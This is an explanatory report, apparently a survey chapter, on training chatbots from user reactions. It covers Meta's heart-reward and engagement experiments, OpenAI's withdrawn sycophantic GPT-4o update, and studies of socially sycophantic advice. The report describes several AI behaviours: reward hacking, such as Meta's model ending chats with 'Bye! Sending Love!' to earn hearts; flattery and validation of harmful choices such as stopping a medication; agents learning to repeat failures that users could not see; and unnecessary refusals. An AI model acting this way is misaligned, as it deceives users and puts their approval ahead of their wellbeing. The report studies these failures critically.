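The researchers trained a reward model with 8 billion parameters on a million replies, 100,000 of which had received a heart. The model takes up to ten turns of the conversation as input and estimates the probability that the latest reply will receive a heart. Given one reply that received a heart and one that did not, it scores the first higher about 85% of the time.

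The proxy also predicted how whole models would perform. The researchers used it to score the replies of ten versions of Meta's chat model to the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the rate of heart reactions in live A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions. Meta had not trained any of these versions directly to earn hearts, so this figure describes the proxy before optimization, when the ratings in the damp-wall example also looked good.

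Heart reactions contain little information about accuracy. The reward model was poor at distinguishing true replies from false ones, and Han and colleagues expected it to be useful only for tone and style. It also tended to give justified refusals low scores, because users rarely reward refusals. Filtering the training data barely reduced this bias, so the team relied on a separate safety reward to counteract it.

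### More hearts and more goodbyes

Meta then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model. Each version's reward gave a weight of 0.7 to helpfulness, based on annotators' comparisons, 0.3 to safety, and 0, 0.1 or 0.3 to predicted hearts. During training, the model wrote four responses to each prompt and learned from the one with the highest score. After training, the researchers randomly assigned users to the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

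| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The safety figures come from a separate set of test prompts, and the helpfulness figures from the reward model trained on annotators' comparisons.

With a base rate of 0.1%, a 28% increase means about 1,280 hearts per million replies instead of 1,000. A difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 4.4 × 10⁻⁹). The 9.7% increase is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%. The calculation also treats every prompt as independent, although Meta assigned users rather than prompts, and one person's reactions probably resemble each other. Allowing for this would widen the interval, perhaps enough to include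 zero.

Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%. These percentages are not very informative, because only differences between Bradley-Terry rewards are meaningful. If the scores follow the usual formula, a gap of 0.25 points means that annotators would prefer the baseline's reply about 56% of the time, and a gap of 0.07 about 52%. The loss was therefore modest, and it was a loss in predicted annotator ratings, not a measured harm to users.

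The model learned to say goodbye because replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to receive a heart in the training data, since people often press the heart as they leave. When one user typed a series of gibberish messages, the most heavily trained version said goodbye after each of them. The researchers give "Bye! Sending Love!" as a typical closing line. They report visible reward hacking only in this version, but in one of their examples from the milder version, the model answers a greeting by saying that it was nice chatting. Both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

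Real users did give more hearts, so the model was not just exploiting errors in the reward model's predictions. But hearts could increase without the better conversations that Meta wanted them to represent. The largest increases came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Hearts had been attractive as a signal because they were associated with users returning, yet a chatbot that ends conversations early might even drive those users away. However, Han and colleagues report only how often users gave hearts in the A/B test and leave training for retention to future work. They also do not say whether Meta released either heart-trained version more widely.

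They suggest rewarding hearts only when a reply also has a high helpfulness score, instead of adding the two rewards together. This should discourage a goodbye in reply to a greeting, because annotators would presumably dislike it. It would do less to prevent replies that please both annotators and users but turn out badly later.

### A week of use as the outcome

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's work on characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal is engagement, meaning how often and how much people use the product. Annotators compare replies by how engaging they seem, and a reward model learns from these comparisons. The annotators' ratings are a proxy for use, and Meta checks in a seven-day A/B test whether people use the new model more.

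Nie and colleagues report two measures, engagement breadth and engagement depth. Breadth is the share of periods in the week during which a person uses the product, averaged over everyone in the group. Depth is the average total use among people who used the product at all. The team does not specify what it counts as use, which could be messages or minutes.

Depth can rise even if nobody uses the product more. Suppose 50 people send 2 messages a week and another 50 send 20, for an average of 11. If a new version drives away 20 of the light users, the average among the rest rises to 13.25, a 20% gain in depth. Breadth would normally fall, so it helps to report both.

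Meta developed 15 versions of the model between January 2024 and April 2025, eight of them after the public launch in July 2024. Seven of those eight increased engagement, with the largest gains being 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Version 11 raised depth by 18.2%, and because it also raised breadth by 4.5%, the increase in depth is unlikely to have come from losing light users.

Some of these gains came from changes other than training on ratings. Adding image generation raised breadth by 1.7% in version 9. Version 10, which could send pictures without being asked and had other improvements, raised it by another 2.1%. A seven-day test may also pick up users' interest in something new, and it ends before the second week, which Han and colleagues used to measure retention.

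The share of replies that violated a character's instructions also fell, from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8, and unnecessary refusals in users' conversations fell from over 20% to under 5% by the last version. But by version 7, training had reduced the model's score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics, from 68.0% to 50.5%, and its score on a basic programming test from 86.0% to 66.6%.

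A week of use is a more reasonable measure of success for an entertainment product than for medical or financial advice. People who keep talking to a character probably enjoy it, but they may later wish they had spent the time differently, and engagement figures cannot measure that regret.

### The failure of version 12

Before each release, Nie and colleagues calculated a win rate, the share of comparisons in which the reward model scored the new version's reply above the old version's. Successful versions usually had win rates of 50% to 65%. Version 12 reached 70.7% on prompts from users but only 43.7% on prompts from internal testing. In its A/B test, breadth rose by just 0.05% and depth fell by 2.9%.

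Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the model into replies that the reward model could not score reliably. They now treat a large difference between the two win rates as a warning, and they try to keep win rates below 65%, ideally around 60%. They followed this rule for the next three versions, and engagement rose again. The precaution is sensible, but the threshold is based on only a few releases and one clear failure.

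The reason users disliked version 12 is less clear. It used far more emojis than most versions, and Meta changed its annotation guidelines and training data in response. But emoji use had also spiked in version 11, one of the most successful releases, so emojis alone do not explain version 12's failure.

The failure also provides little evidence about user feedback, because the main reward model was trained on annotators' ratings. It shows that those ratings can also stop tracking users' behavior under stronger optimization.

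Reward models also became outdated quickly. One trained on comparisons collected up to late September 2024 picked annotators' preferred reply in 61% of interactive chats from its latest batch, but in only 51% of those from late December, barely better than guessing. A model trained on data that included the December batch was right 67% of the time. In another A/B test, training on prompts from the latest model's conversations gave 10.6% more depth than training on prompts from earlier versions. Part of Meta's success may therefore have come from replacing the proxy often, before the model's conversations differed too much from those annotators had judged.

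### Why Meta kept user signals out of the main reward

The team also trained models to predict five user signals: continuing the chat within ten minutes, a heart, a thumbs up, a thumbs down and written feedback. In a small study, the predictions for continuing and for thumbs up agreed well with the annotator-based reward model. The team still decided not to use them as direct rewards in reinforcement learning, because it had found four biases.

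Users often ignore a clarifying question and give a thumbs up only to the final answer. A model rewarded for thumbs up therefore learns to give a long answer when it should ask what the person means. This may also be why Meta's heart-trained models asked fewer questions.

Users also tend to react at the end of a conversation, when they are saying thanks and good night, so training on reactions rewards flattery. Nie and colleagues compare this to the sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT.

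The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model can predict reactions fairly well from the activity alone. A model that relies on this may give similar scores to good and bad replies to the same prompt. It could also give a reply a higher score for steering the user toward an activity that attracts more positive reactions.

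Finally, reactions reflect what happened earlier in the conversation. Someone who is already pleased may give a thumbs up to a mediocre reply, and that reply then gets credit for the ones before it.

Because of these biases and the failure of version 12, Meta used only the predictions for continuing and for thumbs up, and only in rejection sampling, which trains the model to imitate the highest-scoring of several replies. User signals still influence training, but as extra scores alongside the annotators' preferences. Giving them a small role probably matters more than using rejection sampling, which is not a safeguard in itself, since the heart-trained models had also learned from the best of several replies.

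### What users write back

Continuing a chat is an ambiguous signal because people also continue to complain. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu et al., 2025) used GPT-4o to classify the user messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. It found that 1.25% of the messages expressed praise or satisfaction, while 26.5% refined the request or gave feedback on the previous reply. After the fifth turn, such refinements made up 83% of user messages.

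In these messages, users can explain what was wrong, and they sometimes report an early downstream outcome, such as an error from running the code. A thumbs up given immediately after reading contains neither.

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested how much these details help. They inserted errors into strong answers to 500 difficult questions and asked models to revise the answers, with or without simulated feedback. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86% of the errors without feedback and 96% with it. The much smaller Qwen3-8B went from 43% to 78%.

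In a smaller test, Qwen3-8B fixed 49% of the errors without feedback, 60% when told only that something was wrong (the equivalent of a thumbs down), 66% when told what was wrong, and 81% when told how to fix it. The full correction improved the rate about three times as much as the thumbs down did.

The researchers then used 1,000 pieces of feedback from real conversations. Gemini 3 Flash's success rate rose from 70% to 89%, and Qwen's from 26% to 53%. But another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, often missed the improvement when it compared the revisions, with ties allowed. In cases where only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem, it chose that revision 34% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% for Qwen. A developer who relies on such a judge may therefore conclude that user feedback is useless even when it has corrected mistakes.

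The figures from real conversations are less reliable than those from the inserted errors. A model judged whether each revision had fixed the problem, and its agreement with human annotators was weak for real conversations (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement) but much stronger for inserted errors (0.81). Even with inserted errors, the judge chose Gemini's corrected revision only 55% of the time. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested revisions of individual answers, not models trained on feedback.

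### When training on feedback helps

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, turn a follow-up message into a training signal without asking anyone for a rating. They give the model the user's next message in advance and measure how this changes the probability of each token in its original reply. The signal for a token is

log(probability with the follow-up / probability without it)

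For example, a user asks for a yes or no answer to whether water is wet, the model replies with a full sentence, and the user complains that they asked for only yes or no. If this complaint lowers a token's probability from 60% to 10%, the token's signal is log(0.1/0.6), or about −1.8, and training makes that token less likely. An unrelated follow-up usually changes the probabilities very little, so the model learns little from it.

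The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 conversations selected for signs of feedback, such as complaints and corrections. The model improved on all five main benchmarks. For example, its score rose from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instruction following, and from 14.0 to 15.5 on difficult mathematics and coding prompts. Training on randomly chosen conversations instead raised the AlpacaEval score only to 50.7 and lowered the score on the difficult prompts to 13.4.

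Jin and colleagues instead had a model rewrite replies that users had criticized, and trained it to prefer the new versions. They discarded rewrites that a reward model scored below the original, and found this filtering essential. In a separate experiment, simulated users pointed out which step in a mathematical solution was wrong without correcting it. Training on these conversations raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. This feedback was unusually reliable, however, because the simulated users' complaints were based on human checks of each step.

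Praise is riskier to learn from. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that requests followed by praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. In the examples they read, users often praised the model for not refusing an inappropriate request, and some praised it to encourage further harmful answers. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk, since their method cannot distinguish a helpful correction from an attempt to steer the model toward unsafe behavior.

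Liu and colleagues used KTO to train two small models to favor replies that had drawn praise and avoid those that had drawn complaints. On WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users, Vicuna-7B's score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 or 24.3, depending on which of two sets of conversations it was trained on. Mistral-7B's score barely changed with one set and improved considerably with the other.

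They also trained models on answers that the stronger GPT-4o-mini had rewritten in response to complaints. When they trained Vicuna on WildChat conversations, the rewritten answers gave better results on short test questions than answers GPT-4o-mini had written without seeing the complaint (6.86 against 6.38 out of 10), but worse results on WildBench (23.4 against 28.0). This is possibly because training on complaints teaches a model to guess at unstated wishes, which is unhelpful when a request is already clear. But GPT-4 graded both tests, so some of the drop on WildBench could reflect the kind of judging error that Don-Yehiya and colleagues found, and nobody has yet repeated the training with a better judge.

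### When the user cannot see the result

Reading a user's reaction correctly is not enough if the user does not know what happened. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested this with small models that worked for simulated users by day and trained on selected attempts each night. A separate model chose those attempts based on the users' reactions.

In an online shop, where the simulated users knew whether a purchase was right, their politeness was the main problem. One version of the reader treated warm thanks for an unsuccessful attempt as approval. After learning from such attempts on the first night, three of five models collapsed and mostly stopped buying anything.

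Kongsilp then built a version that first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result. After 14 days, four of five models scored between 53 and 60 out of 100, close to the 63 for models that learned from true outcomes. By day 60, these four had fallen to between 9 and 22, although few of the attempts they had learned from were failures. The cause of the decline is unknown.

In customer service, the simulated customers could not see the database that showed whether the agent had completed their request. The reader usually interpreted their thanks correctly, but 80% of the conversations it selected were failures. Over 30 days, the larger of two models (1.7 billion parameters) fell from completing 23% of test tasks to 4%. Models that learned only from true successes also fell, to 13%, and with three runs of each kind, the difference between 4% and 13% could be due to chance.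 The gap was clearer on airline tasks, where models that learned from true successes finished at 35% and those that learned from reactions at 2%.

As in the booking experiment by Williams and colleagues, users approved of failures they could not see. Here the agent learned to repeat them. Kongsilp's users were all simulated and the models were tiny, so the size of the effect may not carry over to commercial products. Kongsilp recommends learning from a reaction only when the user could check the result, and suggests also using later actions, such as returning an item or canceling a booking.

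## The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Three days later it began withdrawing the update because the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI had trained the new version partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and said afterwards that these ratings had probably made the problem worse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so this is probably the most prominent case of a developer partly blaming immediate user feedback for a fault in a released product. But the update also included several other changes, and OpenAI has not published an experiment that separates their effects.

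### From release to rollback

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), posted on May 2, gives the timetable. The rollout started on Thursday, April 24, and ended the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation, to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

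Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, that when a user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Other replies were more worrying. A Reddit user said ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medication, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026). *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, citing Bloomberg, reports that another user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness, which ChatGPT supplied.

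OpenAI said that, besides flattering users, the model validated doubts, fueled anger, urged people to act impulsively and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI has not published how often any of this happened.

### The new reward

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o since launching it in May 2024. For each one, it typically tested many small adjustments separately, then combined them into one model and evaluated that. The reinforcement learning used several rewards, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety, following the Model Spec (OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave) and whether users liked the response.

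OpenAI intended the April update to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data, among other things. One change added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. It does not explain how it turned the ratings into a reward or how much weight it gave them.

OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It does not say what that signal was. Because training responds to the total reward, adding a new reward can reduce the influence of an old one without altering it. If the new reward favors a sycophantic reply, a candid reply gets the higher total only if the old reward favors it by a larger margin. OpenAI adds that user feedback can favor more agreeable responses,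 which probably amplified the shift.

User memory may also have contributed to the sycophancy. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally. The chatbots trained by Williams and colleagues used user profiles to target particular users, but OpenAI does not report that GPT-4o used memory this way.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post from earlier that week, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It also says OpenAI already trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, whereas the May 2 post describes the reward based on them as an addition. Both could be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in another way. If the ratings had already shaped earlier versions of GPT-4o, they may have caused some of the sycophancy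 in those versions too.

### Why the tests did not stop the release

Before the release, OpenAI tested the update on fixed sets of prompts covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The results generally looked good, even on the tests of behavior. The company then ran an A/B test with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new version.

OpenAI judges such A/B tests by thumbs ratings, choices between two responses shown side by side, and usage patterns. The test of the April update therefore relied partly on the same kind of rating that training had just begun to reward. If people give more thumbs up to flattery, both the reward and the test will favor it, so a good test result is weak evidence that the new reward has done no harm. Immediate ratings had a similar limitation in the shopping study by Liang and colleagues.

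OpenAI also asks experienced model designers to talk to each new version, a step it calls a "vibe check". Some thought this version felt slightly off, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. According to OpenAI, sycophancy did not come up explicitly in this testing, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while.

No test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but had not yet included their work in that process. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users, rather than harm to well-meaning users from a model that agrees with them.

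OpenAI had to weigh good test results and apparently satisfied users against the impressions of a few testers. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The choice is understandable, since designers can dislike a style that most users are happy with. But OpenAI did not run a sycophancy test on the update, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out. Such a test might still have missed the problem, because standard sycophancy tests hardly detected the harmful chatbots that Williams and colleagues had trained.

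### What employees told the New York Times

Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs. Much of the reporters' account of the internal decision comes from unnamed sources.

OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions of the April update and kept the few with the best scores for intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, users preferred the responses of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four unnamed employees. The article does not give the size of the increase or the length of the test.

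An unnamed member of the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had found that HH felt off, and that it prolonged conversations and praised the user too much. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss this as sycophancy. Their account is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that sycophancy did not come up explicitly in hands-on testing, unless the Slack discussion never became part of the formal test results. If the three employees are right, OpenAI's staff had more than a vague unease and had already identified the problem.

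Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said on the record that OpenAI hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used the chatbot, which was controversial inside the company. By April 2025, the share of people returning daily or weekly had become an important measure of success.

The reported return rates suggest that a longer horizon alone might not have solved OpenAI's problem. Whether users come back the next day is a later signal than a thumbs up, and Meta used similar behavior to judge its own models. HH apparently looked better than the alternatives by this measure too.

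OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong said the company pays attention to return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. But OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had studied 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, and the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This is a further reason to doubt that a return visit means the previous one helped, although it does not establish that heavy use harmed them.

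The people in the A/B test had liked HH, but OpenAI's most vocal users hated it as soon as it was released. People may enjoy praise for their own ideas but dislike seeing screenshots of the chatbot praising everybody's. People who complain online are also not a random sample of users. Without published ratings from the days after the release, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the average user had come to dislike the update by the time the company withdrew it.

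### How much the thumbs ratings contributed

OpenAI publicly described its explanation as an early assessment, saying that each change may have played a part and that user feedback likely amplified the result. Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite, writing that OpenAI's teams examined what went into HH and found that the cause was giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked. They do not attribute this finding to a particular person or describe any experiment behind it.

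To measure how much the thumbs reward contributed, OpenAI would have to retrain the model without it and compare the results. Even then, the answer might depend on what else was in the update. Suppose a model chooses between a candid and a flattering reply, both equally likely at first, and β, the weight on staying close to the starting model, is 0.2. The existing rewards put the candid reply ahead by 1 point. The thumbs reward adds 0.7 points to the flattering reply, and the other changes together add 0.5. With these invented numbers, the formula for the optimal policy gives the following results.

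| Changes included | Lead of the candid reply | Share of flattering replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.7% |
| Other changes only | 0.5 | 8% |
| Thumbs reward only | 0.3 | 18% |
| Thumbs reward and other changes | −0.2 | 73% |

In the example, adding the thumbs reward makes flattery about 18 points more common on its own and about 65 points more common after the other changes, so the size of its effect depends on which changes are already in place. A company could therefore test its changes separately, find each of them tolerable, and still be surprised by the combination. OpenAI says that each change had looked beneficial individually.

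There is good evidence that the thumbs reward was not the only cause of the sycophancy. The rollback returned ChatGPT to a version from late March, known internally as GG. Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. In March, before HH was released, Altman and other leaders had already received a wave of strange emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. If the thumbs reward was new in April, something else had made the March version so flattering.

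The experiments by Williams and colleagues and Meta's experience with user reactions make it plausible that thumbs ratings shifted GPT-4o's behavior in the direction OpenAI describes, but they cannot show how much of its behavior in April came from those ratings.

This update also cannot account for all of the reported harm from ChatGPT. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with the chatbot. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. Some of these people had talked to ChatGPT for weeks or months, but the update was available for only a few days.

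### Process changes and attachment to GPT-4o

OpenAI promised to block releases over problems such as hallucination, deception and personality, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, offer some versions to volunteers first and announce even subtle updates. These changes address how OpenAI chooses which model to release, so they would help even if the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had not contributed to the sycophancy.

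In the shorter post, OpenAI made its most direct promise about training, saying that it was revising its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction." The list of improvements in the May 2 post does not include this promise, and neither post explains how OpenAI would measure long-term satisfaction.

Users' reactions when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o suggest that long-term satisfaction could also be a poor guide. In August 2025 the company made GPT-5 the default. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the new model was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. They had used GPT-4o long enough to form a considered opinion, so they would probably have rated it highly if asked again after several months. Some may have been right that it was good for them, while others may have become dependent on it, and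 a satisfaction score would not distinguish the two groups.

OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which would be about 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users. By mid-October, Altman was ready to accommodate users who missed ChatGPT's earlier warmth, and customers could choose among personalities such as "candid" and "friendly".

OpenAI still faced commercial pressure. In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users, according to four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

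OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report from October 2026, reports at least 13 lawsuits against the company over alleged harm from that model. Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* reports that Arizona's attorney general also sued on October 14, 2026. She accuses OpenAI of concealing features that make ChatGPT flatter people to keep them on the platform. No court has yet tested that allegation, which goes further than OpenAI's account of sycophancy as unintended.

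### Measuring sycophancy after GPT-4o

OpenAI has since introduced the missing sycophancy test. In the GPT-5 system card, its public safety report on the model, OpenAI gives scores of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model, where lower is better. The test used fixed conversations that resembled real ones and might provoke a sycophantic reply. In early measurements on real traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o for free users and 75% less common for paying users. The traffic figures are more informative because a developer can train a model to do well on a fixed test without changing its other behavior much.

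In October 2025, after working with more than 170 mental health experts, OpenAI published an addendum with a further test for emotional reliance. This test is closer to the concern about longer horizons, since reliance develops over many conversations. Outside OpenAI, Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it could not pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. Digital Trends also reports that the nonprofit laboratory Transluce found the later GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce potentially delusional beliefs or encourage unhealthy dependence.

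In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) measured how well OpenAI's models follow the whole Model Spec, which discourages sycophancy. GPT-5 Thinking graded the models' responses in 596 short conversations. GPT-4o complied in 72% of them, GPT-5 Instant in 82% and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. Some of the difference is due to changes in the Spec after OpenAI trained the older models. The percentages are averages over everything from formatting to dangerous requests, so a model's overall score could rise even if it became more sycophantic. The grader also judged only the text of each response, not its consequences.

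OpenAI gives sycophancy less prominence in the system cards for its latest models. *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has no heading for it in the sections on health, hallucinations or alignment, though it has one for simulated mental health conversations, where excessive agreement would matter. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the October card for the models in ChatGPT, adds a benchmark called MentalHealthBench. The hallucinations section of each card has a heading for performance in cases flagged by users. User feedback can evidently help OpenAI find errors to test for, which is safer than rewarding the responses people like.

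On October 29, 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, its model for free users, to make its answers shorter and less flattering. The new version made more factual errors than the version from three weeks earlier on all six of OpenAI's measures, although fewer than the August model, as Infobae reports. Its score on HealthBench, a set of health questions, fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100, and its score on the harder questions fell from 27.2 to 22.8. On MentalHealthBench it fell from 51.7 to 48.7, a drop of about two standard errors if the older score was as uncertain as the new one.

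In its announcement, OpenAI did not compare how much each version flatters people. It is also unclear whether the reduction in flattery caused any of the errors, since the answers also became 12% shorter. Removing opening compliments makes replies more pleasant for people who dislike them, but the chatbot can still endorse a bad plan.

### Immediate approval in the October 2026 Model Spec

On the same day, OpenAI published a new version of the Model Spec that addresses this deeper form of sycophancy. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes how the Spec was reorganized around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that calls optimizing for "immediate approval" a failure. Under the Spec, a model should also consider how the user might respond if they had relevant information,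 saw consequences they had overlooked or had a chance to think more carefully.

The Spec's example is an angry email that the user may regret sending. The model can raise this possibility and help the user reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of their eventual decision as one they have already made, because that would replace sycophancy with paternalism. It has to present the likely consequences during the conversation and leave the decision to the user. In the simulated hindsight of Liang and colleagues, by contrast, a prediction of the outcome determines the reward.

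In another example, a user who once said they were a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision. The model should not slant its summary to match. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), users can ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer such a request from what it thinks they want to hear. Under the Spec, users' feedback and context are also evidence of how they like responses to be written. Separating style from viewpoint is sensible in principle, but one thumbs up can reflect both a response's style and its agreement with the user.

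Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. The political example fits that criticism. Harder cases would include deciding how often a chatbot should question a plan the user has already thought through, or how to respond when someone asks only for encouragement.

The Model Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and the company admits that its current models do not fully behave that way. Readers cannot tell from the Spec which rewards the models are trained on. The Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI added the reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to GPT-4o's training.

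OpenAI says it will improve its models using research, real-world use and public feedback. But it does not appear to have disclosed whether it still uses thumbs ratings as a reward signal for ChatGPT's models, how much weight they carry, or whether it ever began weighting long-term satisfaction, as it promised. The summary of GPT-6 Astra's training content that OpenAI published under the European Union's AI Act describes sources of data, such as partners and web crawling. A list of sources does not show how OpenAI uses ratings, because the same thumbs-down rating can be used to test a model, filter its training data or provide a reward signal.

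## Personal advice that users rate highly and what follows from it

Advice about a quarrel or a breakup can't be checked against a correct answer, so it is hard to say when a high rating is mistaken. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that people trusted and preferred a chatbot that took their side in a conflict, although it left them more certain that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. In real conversations with Anthropic's Claude, users were more likely to give a thumbs up when the conversation risked distorting their beliefs or decisions. Both findings concern what people like, so they don't depend on how a company uses the ratings. But most of the outcomes were intentions people stated soon afterwards or signs a language model found in transcripts, and people can reasonably disagree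 about which are harms.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues measured what they call social sycophancy, in which a chatbot affirms the user's actions, outlook or self-image. A chatbot can do this even while contradicting the user, for example by telling someone who admits to having done something wrong that they did what was right for them.

The researchers tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and open models such as Llama 3 and DeepSeek. They used 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 6,560 statements about harmful acts such as faking a supervisor's signature. Another language model judged whether each response explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

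On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, which appears to be a difference in percentage points averaged over the three sets of prompts. On the requests for advice, people endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48 points higher. The models sided with the Reddit posters in 51% of cases. The human rate was zero because the researchers had picked only posters the forum had judged to be in the wrong. The models endorsed the harmful acts 47% of the time, and the article reports no human rate for these.

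The rates for advice and harmful acts count only responses that took a clear side. The median model did so in 885 responses to requests for advice and 1,432 responses to harmful acts. About half of those clear responses to harmful acts endorsed them, so a typical model explicitly endorsed roughly one in ten of all the harmful acts. This may understate the problem, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

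The human answers to the requests for advice came from popular Reddit replies and professional columnists, so they mostly reflect American norms. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) say in the study's preprint that they wanted to describe how common affirmation is, not to define how a model should behave. The finding that people affirm less than chatbots do is not enough to show that people affirm the right amount.

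### Three experiments with affirming advice

To test how such advice affects people, Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four dilemmas from the Reddit forum. The forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong in all four, but GPT-4o had disagreed. Half of the participants read a reply that affirmed the poster's actions, and half read one that criticized those actions. The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the second varied whether participants believed that a person or an AI had written it.

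In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers instructed the chatbot either to affirm or to criticize users, and checked that the affirming version endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do. Participants in all three experiments then answered questions on seven-point scales. The table shows the estimated effect of affirming advice compared with critical advice.

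| Outcome | Dilemmas, style varied | Dilemmas, source varied | Live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |

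The effects were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, but none disappeared. In the live chats, people felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. These percentages compare average scores, so they do not mean that 10% fewer people would have apologized.

A warm style made no significant difference to either of these outcomes. Participants thought less of a reply when they believed an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much. Removing the friendly phrases without changing the verdict, or labelling replies as AI-written, would therefore probably not solve the problem.

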